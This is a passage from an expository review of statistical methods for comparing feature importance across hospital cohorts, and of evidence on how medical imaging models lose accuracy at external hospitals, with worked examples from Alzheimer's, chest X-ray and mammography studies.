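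The figures don't show that the cohorts are alike, either. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.022 to 0.062, so the hippocampus could matter slightly more in B or much more in A. The researchers would need about nine times as many test patients in each cohort to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.020.

Unequal cohort sizes make conflicting results even more likely. Suppose the hippocampus has a true importance of 0.040 in both cohorts, but A has 900 test patients and B has 225. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of patients, so they are 0.015 in A and 0.030 in B. The hippocampus will be significant at the 5% level in 76% of studies of A and 27% of studies of B. In 56% of such pairs of studies, it will be significant in A but not in B. Even with 900 patients in each cohort, it would be significant in only one of them 36% of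 the time.

Testing the difference directly avoids this error, but researchers usually compare many regions. Even if two cohorts don't differ at all, testing 116 regions at the 5% significance level will flag about six as different, so researchers need to correct that level for the number of regions.

The loss can also differ between cohorts because the disease is more common in one than in the other. Suppose a sign appears in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones at both hospitals. Knowing the sign lowers the average cross-entropy loss by 0.19 at a hospital where half the patients are sick, but by only 0.07 where 10% are sick. The sign is equally good evidence at both hospitals, so the difference in its measured importance comes from prevalence. Researchers can remove this effect by weighting the test patients so that both cohorts have the same prevalence and adjusting the models'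 probabilities to match.

### Different models from the same data

The standard errors above cover only the variation that comes from which patients happened to be in the test set. Training adds more variation, because many models can fit the same data equally well while using different features. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, because the data and the training procedure don't determine which of these models developers get.

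*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues, 2023) shows how much a variable's importance can change when a dataset is resampled. The researchers bootstrapped a simulated dataset of 124 observations, drawing 500 new datasets from it by sampling with replacement. For each new dataset, they found the Rashomon set, which contains every model of a given type whose loss is within a chosen margin of the best one. The number of models in the set ranged from ten to more than ten thousand. In one resampled dataset, the importance of a particular variable ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across these models, so some of them did without it. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which would suggest that every good model needs it. Two researchers who each had one of these datasets would disagree about the variable, although both datasets came from the same 124 observations.

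Their remedy is to report a distribution of importance instead of a single value. For any level k, they calculate

average over resampled datasets of (good models in which the variable's importance is at most k) / (all good models)

At k = 0, this gives the average share of good models that gain nothing from the variable. If the share is close to zero, the variable's importance doesn't depend on which good model the researchers trained.

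Listing every good model is feasible for small decision trees but not for image networks. A practical substitute is to train the network several times, with different starting weights and on resampled patients, and measure the importance of each region in every run. This method probably understates how much importance varies among good models, because it covers only the models that the training procedure tends to find.

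Suppose the importance of the hippocampus in the earlier example also varies between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.020. If the researchers train one network per cohort, the standard error of each estimate is √(0.015² + 0.020²), or 0.025, and the p-value for the difference between cohorts rises from 0.35 to 0.57. Averaging ten runs per cohort reduces the training part of the standard error to 0.006 and brings the p-value back below 0.4. More runs can't reduce the 0.015 that comes from having few patients.

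Knockoffs, the fake measurements that serve as controls for real ones, have the same problem, because researchers generate them at random. Ren and Barber (2022), in *Derandomized knockoffs*, note that repeated runs on the same data can select very different features. Their solution is to repeat the procedure and average the results. In each run, every selected region gets the score

number of regions / (1 + number of regions with strongly negative scores)

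and every other region gets 0. The final list contains the largest group of k regions whose average scores are all at least the number of regions divided by (q × k), where q is the chosen false discovery rate.

For example, suppose there are ten regions, q is 20%, and no run produces a strongly negative score. A region that every run selects has an average of 10, and one that half the runs select has an average of 5. If five regions average 10 and a sixth averages 5, the procedure keeps only the five. Keeping five regions requires each to average at least 10/(0.2 × 5) = 10, and keeping six would require each to average at least 10/(0.2 × 6) ≈ 8.3, which the sixth does not. Ren and Barber prove that the averaged procedure still keeps the false discovery rate below q. In their simulations, its selected lists varied much less between runs, and it detected about as many real effects.

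If two runs on cohort A produce different lists, then a difference between A's list and B's is weak evidence that the cohorts differ.

### Training on each cohort and testing on both

Researchers usually train one model on cohort A and measure the importance of each image region in A's patients, then do the same for B. This changes both the model and the patients, so a difference in importance could come from either. A crossed design separates the two effects by testing both models on both groups of patients.

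In the earlier example of two hospitals with different scanners, B's scanner measured the hippocampus less precisely, so B's best model gave it less weight. If importance is the fall in AUC when researchers remove the hippocampus from a model's score, the four results are:

| | Hospital A's patients | Hospital B's patients |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A's model | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Hospital B's model | 0.09 | 0.06 |

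Comparing each model only in its own hospital would give 0.10 and 0.06 but would not show why they differ. The full table shows that both models gain more from the hippocampus in A's patients than in B's, so most of the difference comes from the patients and their scans. This is expected, because only the scanner differs between the hospitals.

Other patterns have other explanations:

| Importance of the region | Likely explanation | What to check |
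|---|---|---|
| High for A's models and low for B's, in both groups of patients | The models learned to use different features | Whether models from repeated training on A alone differ as much |
| High for both models in A's patients and low in B's | The region is more informative in A, or easier to measure there | Prevalence, severity, disease subtypes and scanners |
| High for A's model in A's patients, but near or below zero in B's | The link between region and diagnosis doesn't hold in B | Hospital markers, treatment devices and co-occurring diseases |
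| Similar in all four cases | No sign of a difference | Whether the confidence intervals are narrow enough to exclude one |

An importance below zero means the model does worse with the region's real values than with invented ones. A shortcut whose association with the diagnosis reverses at the new hospital would cause this, but so would a legitimate feature whose meaning changes, such as heart size in the earlier pneumonia example. The crossed design can show that a relationship has changed, but not whether the relationship ever reflected disease.

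The design also needs a baseline for how much results differ by chance. One option is to divide cohort A at random into two halves, train a model on each and fill in the same table. Because both halves come from one cohort, any differences between them are due to chance. The A and B models should also train on groups the size of these halves, because smaller training sets give less stable models. Matching the sizes also keeps a large cohort from appearing to have more informative regions only because its network had enough examples to learn faint signs.

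If the difference follows the patients, the next step is to find out how their images differ. Javanbakhat, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging*, describe a method that could help. A trained network converts each image into a list of numbers. The test statistic for groups of n and m images is

nm / (n + m) × (distance between the two groups' average lists)²

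To get a p-value, the researchers shuffle the group labels many times and count how often the statistic is at least as large as it was with the original labels. They then trace the statistic back through the network to map the areas that contribute most to the difference. They applied this to groups such as healthy and diseased retinas, not to cohorts from different hospitals.

A test comparing images from two hospitals would probably find a significant difference nearly every time, because images contain so many traces of where they were taken. Comparing only patients with the same diagnosis and similar severity would be more useful. Even then, a map of where the images differ may show differences that have no bearing on diagnosis.

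### Regions that are informative in every cohort

Instead of looking for differences, researchers can look for regions that carry diagnostic information in all the cohorts. Li, Sesia and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for consistent associations with a multi-environment knockoff filter*, developed a test for this. An environment can be any separate population or method of collecting data, such as a hospital cohort. Their null hypothesis for a region is:

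in at least one cohort, the region adds nothing about the diagnosis once the other regions are known

Rejecting it means that the region is informative in every cohort.

Testing each cohort separately and keeping the regions that appear on every list doesn't control the share of false findings among the regions kept. Suppose there are 85 regions, of which 5 are informative in both cohorts, 40 only in A and 40 only in B. Each cohort's list contains all 45 of its informative regions and 5 false findings, so 10% of each list is wrong. A false finding in A must be one of the 40 regions informative only in B, so it is also on B's list, and the same is true in reverse. The two lists therefore share 15 regions, of which 10 (67%) are informative in only one cohort.

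Pooling the patients into one dataset only tests whether a region is informative in the combined population. A strong effect in one large cohort is enough to make it so. If disease prevalence differs between hospitals, pooling can even make a region informative when it is useless at each hospital, as with the metal letters in Zech's X-rays.

The multi-environment filter generates knockoffs and calculates scores separately in each cohort. A region counts as positive only if its scores are positive in every cohort, and its rank value is the product of the scores' absolute values. A region with scores of 3 and 2 is positive with a rank value of 6, whereas one with scores of 5 and −0.5 is not positive and has a rank value of 2.5.

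If a region is uninformative in some cohort, its score there is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it has at most a 50% chance of counting as positive overall. The regions that don't count as positive therefore give a cautious estimate of how many of the positive ones are false. The filter chooses its threshold as the ordinary knockoff method does and has the same minimum number of selections.

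Li and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with a 10% limit on false findings. Taking the overlap of separate lists missed many informative variables when most of them were informative in every cohort, and it included too many false findings when most were informative in only some cohorts. Pooling produced too many false findings in both cases, while the new filter stayed within the limit.

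Requiring evidence from every cohort becomes too strict as the number of cohorts grows, especially if some are small. The method therefore also includes a test of whether a region is informative in at least r of E cohorts. If a region is informative in fewer than r, it must be uninformative in at least E − r + 1, and the signs of its scores in those cohorts behave like coin tosses. With five cohorts and r = 3, there are at least three such tosses, so if all five scores are positive, the p-value is at most (1/2)³, or 0.125. This is weak evidence for a single region, but the filter uses the evidence from all regions to set its threshold.

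In real data, they looked for stretches of DNA associated with traits such as height in 477,475 UK Biobank participants, divided into five groups by ancestry. At one level of detail, pooling everyone gave 3,339 stretches associated with height, but the filter found only 103 in at least two groups, 23 in at least three and 3 in all five. Much of this drop is probably due to a lack of data, since 90% of the participants were in the British group and the smallest group had 3,284 people. Hospitals would face the same problem when comparing one large cohort with several small ones.

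As with ordinary knockoffs, researchers would first have to reduce each scan to a table of measurements, then generate realistic knockoffs for every cohort. In the simplest version of the method, each hospital could calculate its own scores and share those instead of patient data.

A region can pass the test without being a sign of disease. Li and colleagues simulated two cohorts in which inclusion depended partly on the outcome and on certain variables, which created misleading associations. The filter removed these when the cohorts selected people on different variables, but not when they used the same ones. Chest drains would pass for the same reason, because doctors everywhere treat pneumothorax with them. A region can also fail the test because one cohort has too few patients, even if the cohorts don't differ.

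### Comparisons of real cohorts

Schneuwly Diaz, Baghirova and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification*, compared which features were important in three Alzheimer's cohorts: ADNI, the American collection OASIS-3 and the Australian study AIBL. They trained seven kinds of model on ADNI and tested them on all three cohorts. The inputs were measurements rather than images: the thickness of many areas of the cortex, age, sex, education, protein levels in the spinal fluid and the number of copies of APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's.

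| Cohort | People | Range of AUC, Alzheimer's against healthy |
|---|---|---|
| ADNI (unseen patients) | 1,776 in the whole cohort | 0.91–0.94 |
| AIBL | 684 | 0.90–0.92 |
| OASIS-3 | 1,078 | 0.69–0.72 |

The researchers measured a feature's importance by shuffling its values among the test patients and recording how much each patient's loss changed. They ranked the features by the average size of this change and kept the top 30 for each model in each cohort. Four features were in the top 30 in all 21 combinations of model and cohort: APOE ε4, age, and the thickness of the left and right temporal poles, at the front of the temporal lobes.

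The temporal pole is a plausible finding because the region shrinks in Alzheimer's, but the evidence for consistency across cohorts is weaker than the 21 model-cohort combinations suggest. All seven models were trained on the same ADNI patients, so the study varied the test cohort but not the training cohort. It couldn't detect a region that a model trained on OASIS-3 would rely on but the ADNI models ignore. The ranking also ignored the direction of the change in loss, so a feature that made predictions worse in OASIS-3 could rank as high as one that improved them. The overlap shows which features affect the ADNI models' predictions in all three cohorts, but those features may not carry diagnostic information in all of them.

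The data also limited which features could reach the top 30 in every cohort. Spinal fluid measurements were missing for everyone in OASIS-3 and AIBL, and education was missing in AIBL. Shuffling an empty column changes nothing, so neither could qualify. The brain measurements covered only cortical thickness, so the temporal pole wasn't ranked against hippocampal volume.

Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues then tested whether the shared features were sufficient for diagnosis. To avoid choosing and testing features on the same patients, they repeated the selection on 70% of each test set and measured performance on the rest. Only APOE ε4 and the left temporal pole were still selected in every combination. When the models received all the non-imaging features and the left temporal pole as their only brain measurement, their AUCs in ADNI fell from 0.90–0.92 to 0.76–0.80, keeping about two-thirds of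 their advantage over guessing. With the same inputs, the AUCs were 0.57–0.81 in AIBL and 0.59–0.69 in OASIS-3.

Most models ranked patients fairly well using the temporal pole alone, with AUCs of 0.76–0.77 in ADNI and 0.83–0.87 in AIBL. But most also gave every patient the same diagnosis, because all their probabilities were on one side of the 50% threshold. In AIBL, the models did better with this one feature than with the feature plus age, sex and genotype, which is odd because extra information can't hurt an ideal model. The likely reason is that the researchers blanked out features without retraining the models, which had learned to combine a full set of brain measurements. Dai and colleagues retrain their networks on masked images to avoid this problem.

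Nguyen, Ryu and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid multivariate pattern analysis combined with extreme learning machine for Alzheimer's dementia*, reached the opposite conclusion with functional MRI. They distinguished Alzheimer's patients from healthy people with almost 99% accuracy in two cohorts, one of 95 people from ADNI and one of 365 from a hospital in Gwangju, South Korea. The regions with significant differences varied between the cohorts, so they concluded that no single region could serve as a general marker of the disease.

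Nguyen and colleagues' results could have arisen without a real difference between the American and Korean patients. The significant regions also changed within each cohort when the researchers changed which patients they trained on. In the Korean cohort they used ten-fold cross-validation, so any two training sets shared eight-ninths of their patients. If lists of regions vary between such similar groups, they will also vary between two cohorts of the same kind of patient. The American cohort, ADNI, had only 64 people, and the two cohorts also differed in scanners and disease severity. The Korean patients with Alzheimer's averaged 18.6 out of 30 on a standard memory test, against 21.5 in ADNI. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test the difference between the cohorts, so these explanations remain open.

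A much larger comparison used hospital records instead of images. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*, trained a model on 153,821 hospital stays in one American health system to predict sudden kidney damage within 48 hours. They then tested it at five other systems against a version refitted on local data. At one site, the original model had an AUC of 0.71 for any kidney injury, and the refitted one had 0.83. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this wide, because each site had tens of thousands of stays and the confidence intervals were narrow.

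Song and colleagues also looked at which features each refitted model ranked highest and how many sites shared them. These features differed considerably between sites, and the researchers conclude that differences in risk factors between populations caused the loss of accuracy. The study shows that the differences in features and the loss of accuracy occurred together, but not that one caused the other. The hospitals recorded different things, and only 1,933 of the first system's 38,920 variables were available at all six. Some important predictors also reflect local care more than biology. For example, having had a chest X-ray multiplied the predicted odds of kidney injury by about 1.3, and staff decide who gets one. Refitted models can also choose differently among correlated variables, so their top features could differ even if the hospitals' patients had the same risk factors.

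### Dividing a fall in accuracy among its causes

A difference in features is easier to interpret if researchers know what caused the model to lose accuracy. Song and colleagues developed a way to predict how much accuracy a model will lose before a hospital adopts it, without full access to that hospital's data. According to the survey *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, the method adapts the maximum mean discrepancy, a common measure of the distance between two distributions, to estimate the drop in AUC between the refitted and the original model. It estimates only the total loss, not how much each cause contributed.

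To divide the loss, researchers can change one factor at a time. Suppose a model's AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.76 at a new hospital, which has both sicker patients with more confusing illnesses and a different scanner. The researchers estimate what the AUC would be if only one of these had changed:

| | Original scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Original case mix | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| New case mix | 0.84 | 0.76 |

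If the case mix changes first, it accounts for 0.06 of the loss and the scanner for 0.08. If the scanner changes first, it accounts for 0.10 and the case mix for 0.04. Neither order is more correct, so a fair way to divide the loss is to average the two results, which gives 0.05 to the case mix and 0.09 to the scanner. These averages are Shapley values, applied here to causes instead of features.

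The difficult part is estimating the two combinations of case mix and scanner that don't exist at either hospital. For the new case mix on the original scanner, researchers can weight the original test patients so that their age, severity and other illnesses match those at the new hospital. This works only if the original hospital has some patients of every kind that the new one treats, and only for characteristics that both hospitals record. For the original case mix on the new scanner, they can similarly weight the new hospital's patients, or scan some of the original patients on the new type of machine. If they leave out a shift, such as a change in how radiologists label images, its effect will be wrongly attributed to one of the others.

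The estimated shares are also uncertain. If each AUC in the table had an independent standard error of 0.02, the difference of 0.04 between the scanner's share and the case mix's share would have a standard error of 0.028 and a p-value of about 0.16. The hospital would have good evidence that the model's accuracy had fallen, but not that the scanner contributed more to the drop than the case mix.

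## How well imaging models keep their accuracy at other hospitals

A fall in AUC from 0.90 to 0.76, as in the example above, would be larger than most that researchers report. Several systematic reviews have found that most models do a little worse on external data and some do much worse. But most developers never run an external test, and many existing external tests are weak.

### The size of the usual fall

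Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, collected 83 studies, published between January 2015 and April 2021, that tested a diagnostic network on external data. The studies covered 86 networks, and 70 of them did at least slightly worse externally. The full spread, from AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, is very lopsided:

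| Change in AUC on external data | Networks |
|---|---|
| Rise of 0.10 or more | 1 |
| Rise of 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 |
| Change of less than 0.05 | 40 |
| Fall of 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 |
| Fall of 0.10 or more | 21 |

Chance can't explain this pattern. If a model's true AUC is 0.90, a test on 50 sick and 50 healthy patients measures it with a standard error of about 0.03, so some falls of 0.05 will happen by chance. But chance would produce about as many rises as falls, and there are 42 falls of at least 0.05 and only four rises.

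A model that works equally well at two hospitals can still appear to lose accuracy at the second if its internal score was inflated. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026), a study of dental X-rays, identifies one cause of inflation as dividing a dataset by image instead of by patient. CheXNet's developers made this mistake at first. In experiments on retinal scans, the same mistake raised the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of accuracy that runs from −1 to 1, by up to 0.43.

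Yu and colleagues found no study characteristics associated with a larger fall in accuracy. They had 86 networks for different diseases, body parts and scanners, so they could have detected only a strong association.

Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, reviewed a wider field of 535 deep-learning studies from 2015 to 2019. Of these, 109 tested their model at an outside institution, and 77 reported enough detail to compare internal and external scores. Performance fell by 6% on average, ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss, and 60 of the 77 studies lost 10% or less. This result is milder than Yu's, but the two aren't directly comparable because Kelly's review averaged different kinds of scores. Its most common task was segmentation, where a network outlines an organ or tumour and is usually scored on how well its outline overlaps an expert's. The 6%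 average fall therefore doesn't correspond to a fall of 0.06 in AUC.

A newer review by Suleman and colleagues covers 2022 to 2025 and gives a median fall in AUC of about 0.03. Only six studies met its criteria, and its table gives both an internal and an external AUC for four of them, with falls of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.04. The neck-fracture network that raised so many false alarms at a trauma centre isn't among the four. Its AUC fell by about 0.10, according to *SpineMAE*, and including it would raise the median to 0.04. The network with the fall of 0.02 detects multiple sclerosis lesions, and its external AUC was 0.93 with synthetic lesions added to the training scans and 0.84 without them.

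Reviews of single diseases show a similar pattern. *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* pooled 15 studies with internal tests and eight with external ones. The AUC was 0.93 in internal tests and 0.90 in external tests, and sensitivity was 89% and 83%. The review did not compare the same models in both settings, so differences between the models may explain the gap. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* covered models that predict whether treatment before surgery has destroyed the tumour. Between 2019 and 2026, internal AUCs rose slightly while external AUCs drifted down. The external trend is weak evidence because it rests on only 16 results over seven years, but it does not suggest that newer models transfer better.

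### Which models get an external test, and on what data

These averages come from a selected minority of studies, those that included an external test. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) found 213 studies published up to March 2026. Only 40 (18.8%) included an external test, compared with 31% in Kelly's review of radiology as a whole several years earlier. None reported how performance changed with image noise, lower resolution or a different scanner.

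Most of the 40 studies tested their model on another public benchmark, not on patients from a clinic. One of the review's examples is training on the 2020 edition of BraTS, an annual brain-tumour challenge, and testing on the 2021 edition. The two editions have similar images and similar rules for outlining tumours, and may share patients. This may be why external tests made no visible difference. Among the studies that reported an overlap score, those with external tests averaged 0.905 and those without averaged 0.887, a difference that chance could easily produce.

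The problem extends beyond brain tumours. In Kelly's review, 60 of the 169 studies that did external validation used public data for it. Even if a public dataset comes from a different hospital, it may poorly represent the patients a clinic will see, because its creators chose which images to include.

Publication bias probably makes the reported falls in accuracy too small as well. Teams have less reason to publish when their model fails elsewhere, and journals have less reason to accept the paper. Kelly and colleagues suspect this bias because so many of the published models did well on both internal and external data. Its size is unknown because nobody knows how many failures went unpublished. Yu and colleagues advise caution about models that do better on external data than on internal data, since leakage or an unrepresentative test set could be the reason.

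Prospective tests, which enrol patients after the model is ready, would avoid some of these choices, but they are rare. Kelly counted 13 prospective studies out of 535, and Yu found three that collected any of their data prospectively.

External test sets also tend to be small, and the precision of a measured AUC depends mostly on the number of sick patients. If a network reaches an AUC of 0.85 on 720 X-rays, 16 of which show a pneumothorax, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.73 to 0.97. Adding thousands of healthy patients would barely narrow it. A model with an internal AUC of 0.90 may therefore have lost no accuracy, or its AUC may have fallen to about 0.73.

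Testing a model at one external hospital also does not establish how well it will perform at another. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) treated each of several hospitals in turn as the external site and scored every patient by similarity to the development data. Prediction error rose with dissimilarity at every site, but much more steeply at some than at others. The gap between internal and external performance changed when the researchers compared matched patients. A model may therefore perform well at a hospital whose patients resemble those in the development data but poorly at the next one.

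### Seven networks and four chest X-ray collections

A benchmark can avoid publication bias by reporting every combination of training and test data. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* did this with seven network designs and four collections. The researchers trained each design on each collection, which gave 28 networks, and tested every network on all four. They used only X-rays taken from back to front and kept each patient in a single part of the data. The task had six categories, including pneumonia, pneumothorax and "no finding". The table gives the AUC averaged over the categories and over the seven designs:

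| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | **0.81** | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.52 | **0.86** | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.51 | 0.62 | **0.90** | 0.82 |
| PadChest | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.81 | **0.94** |

The internal scores, in bold, average 0.88, and the external scores average 0.63. This drop of 0.25 is several times larger than the drop in any of the reviews, and some of these networks did no better than guessing.

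Differences in patient mix may explain part of the pattern. Images labelled "No finding" made up 75% of PadChest, 69% of ChestX-ray14, 45% of MIMIC-CXR and 23% of CheXpert. Both the internal and the average external scores follow this order, from highest on PadChest to lowest on CheXpert. This is consistent with a spectrum effect, but four collections are too few to establish the link.

Case mix can't explain an AUC of 0.51, and other experiments did far better on similar data. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, also trained a network on ChestX-ray14. Its average AUC over eight findings was 0.82 on 720 X-rays from Stanford, the hospital that supplied CheXpert, compared with 0.86 on unseen ChestX-ray14 patients. In the benchmark, a closely related network scored 0.52 on CheXpert. The two tests covered different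 findings, and one used labels from radiologists while the other used labels from software. But noisy labels alone are unlikely to lower a working detector's AUC to chance level, so the training procedure or the image processing may be responsible. The benchmark doesn't include a check that would distinguish these explanations.

Results also vary widely between similar networks. Of the networks trained on CheXpert, ResNet101 scored 0.88 on PadChest and the closely related ResNeXt101 scored 0.54, although their internal scores were 0.82 and 0.83. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. Each network was trained only once, so the gap could come from the design or from the random starting point. Either way, one network's external score does not reliably predict how well another will transfer between the same two hospitals.

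### When the reference labels change

Measured accuracy also depends on the source of the labels used as correct answers. In Kelly's review, 355 of the 535 studies took their labels from radiologists' reports and only 46 from pathology. A study may test a model against report labels internally and against labels from a panel of radiologists externally, so the source of the labels changes along with the hospital.

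Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, measured the effect of the labels alone. Two consultant radiologists labelled 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge University Hospitals without seeing the reports, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. The same two radiologists then labelled the reports without seeing the images. The results often conflicted:

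- Of 165 patients with atelectasis according to the images, 123 didn't have it according to the reports.
- Of 148 patients with consolidation according to the reports, 93 didn't have it according to the images.

Neither set of labels is fully reliable. The doctor who wrote the report knew the patient's history, which helps to distinguish pneumonia from other causes of a white patch. The radiologists who labelled the images saw only the images, and they often disagreed with each other. Their agreement was only 0.15 for atelectasis, compared with 0.67 for pleural effusion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

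The choice of labels changed the models' scores on the same X-rays. The average AUC for consolidation was 0.77 with the image labels and 0.71 with the report labels. No model had been moved to another hospital, yet this difference of 0.06 is as large as many of the drops that Yu and colleagues counted.

The labels also changed which model looked best. Fytas and colleagues ranked the models with each set of labels and correlated the two rankings. For effusion the correlation was 0.96, so the choice of labels hardly mattered. But for atelectasis, among models pretrained on images and text and then adapted to the hospital, it was 0.21, with wide uncertainty. A hospital choosing among these models for atelectasis could pick a different one depending on which labels it used.

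Differences between test sets can also hide a loss of accuracy. Chapagai and colleagues tested their network on 3,000 X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi, and its AUC over ten findings rose from 0.83 on ChestX-ray14 to 0.89. They think cleaner labels explain the rise, since the Hanoi labels were the consensus of five radiologists, while software had extracted the ChestX-ray14 labels from reports. The Hanoi patients may also have been easier to diagnose.

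### A steady AUC with a threshold that no longer works

A model can keep a good AUC at another hospital and still miss more sick patients, because AUC measures how well the model ranks patients, while doctors act on whether a score is above a threshold. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and that sick patients score 2 points higher than healthy ones on average. The AUC is then 0.92, and a threshold halfway between the two averages gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 84%. If a new scanner lowers everyone's score by 1 point and the threshold stays the same, the AUC is still 0.92, but sensitivity falls to 50% and specificity rises to 98%.

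In an extreme case, Chapagai and colleagues' network detected 42% of patients with oedema in ChestX-ray14 but only 0.8% (one of 121) at Stanford, using the threshold they had set on ChestX-ray14 data. Its AUC for oedema at Stanford was 0.83, so it could still rank patients with oedema above those without it quite well. Sensitivity for an enlarged heart fell from 41% to 14%. For other findings, sensitivity rose. A second network, based on attention, detected 50% of patients with atelectasis in ChestX-ray14 and 70% at Stanford. A hospital therefore couldn't correct all these errors by moving every threshold in the same direction.

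In the seven-network benchmark, most of the errors were false alarms. EfficientNetV2-S, one of the networks trained on CheXpert, had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 68% on CheXpert. With the same thresholds on MIMIC-CXR, its sensitivity rose to 89%, but its specificity fell to 29%.

The same thing can happen to a model with excellent results. Shim and Baek (2026), in *Alzheimer’s Disease Classification Using Population-Referenced Brain Volumetric Percentiles*, measured the volumes of 95 brain regions. They converted each volume to a percentile among 1,833 healthy people, adjusted for age and sex, and combined the percentiles in a weighted sum. They trained the model on 523 people from ADNI and tested it on 72 people in South Korea:

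| | ADNI, unseen people | Korean cohort |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.963 | 0.981 |
| Alzheimer's patients detected | 34 of 37 (92%) | 27 of 36 (75%) |
| Healthy people correctly cleared | 124 of 138 (90%) | 36 of 36 (100%) |

If the model gave both Korean groups lower scores, one would expect lower sensitivity and higher specificity. A lower threshold would probably have detected some of the nine missed patients. The Korean patients were more severely ill on average, scoring 18.7 on a memory test against 22.6 in ADNI, which may have helped to keep the AUC high. Shim and Baek suggest that the model missed milder cases, and this may still be true of some individuals. The cohort is also small, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 86%.

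### Models that kept most of their accuracy

Some models have kept their accuracy at other hospitals, and the evidence is strongest for mammography. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned women in a Swedish screening programme to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software, Transpara, scored each mammogram, and one radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores while two read those with high scores. The radiologists could see the software's output.

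*Augmentation or erosion?* gives the first results, from 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference that chance could just explain (95% confidence interval for the ratio 1.0 to 1.5). The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes a later analysis, in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without, and had 44% less reading to do with it. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were 12% less common with AI support. The reduction wasn't statistically significant, but the aim was to show that AI support did no harm.

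MASAI is better evidence of patient benefit than any AUC, because it measured what happened in a working programme. It doesn't show how much accuracy the software lost when it was used in Sweden, because radiologists made the decisions and could compensate for its errors, and the trial had no internal test for comparison.

Norway's national screening programme allows a more direct comparison between commercial models and one trained on local data. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports an AUC of 0.928 for a commercial model on Norwegian mammograms. Two other commercial models had reached 0.928 and 0.921 on data from the programme, and a model trained on Norwegian data reached 0.925. These AUCs count both cancers found at screening and those that appeared between rounds. If the commercial models had lost much accuracy in Norway,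 the local model should have been clearly better. The four results come from separate studies, so small differences between them mean little.

Scores can change when a model is updated. Among women whose cancer was found at screening, the older version of the commercial model gave the top score of 10 to 87.1%, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%. A programme that sends every mammogram with a score of 10 to two radiologists would have to recheck its workload and how many cancers it misses after the update. Mammography software also doesn't transfer to every machine. Blum and colleagues found that one product gave low scores to images from Philips equipment.

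How researchers choose the mammograms also affects how AI compares with radiologists. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on AI in breast imaging, cites a systematic review in which AI had an AUC of 0.87 and radiologists 0.81 in reader studies, where radiologists read selected cases. AI did about as well as radiologists when it was compared with their original readings of consecutive women in screening programmes.

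Chest X-ray software has also kept a high AUC across hospitals within one country. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues, 2026) describes a network developed on 874,858 X-rays from Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok to detect nine conditions, including tuberculosis, which is common in Thailand. The average AUC was 0.994 on 19,871 unseen images from Siriraj and 0.970 on 5,992 images from 13 other Thai hospitals, of which 1,080 showed tuberculosis. Average sensitivity fell more, from 92.4% to 82.2%, so the share of cases the network missed more than doubled, from about 8% to 18%. The external set had only 47 pneumothorax cases, so the true sensitivity for that condition, measured at 83%, could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 91%. Three of the researchers work for the company that developed the product.

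Suleman and colleagues list a commercial system for detecting prostate cancer on MRI whose AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.91 in external testing. Sensitivity and specificity at its threshold barely changed, going from 96% to 95% and from 68% to 67%. In both tests, the system detected nearly all significant cancers but flagged about a third of the men without significant cancer.

### What the successful models have in common

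Varied training data is the first of three plausible explanations. The prostate system's developers trained it on scans from several centres, and Suleman and colleagues noticed that models with multicentre training tended to lose less accuracy. But the neck-fracture network also had varied training data, and it still raised far too many false alarms at the trauma centre.

In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models* (2024), Harkness, Frangi and colleagues trained ten kinds of network on 20,515 X-rays from 25 British hospital centres. The networks did about as well as radiologists on British patients but poorly at a hospital in Granada, Spain. They also often failed on mild cases and on patients with other lung diseases.

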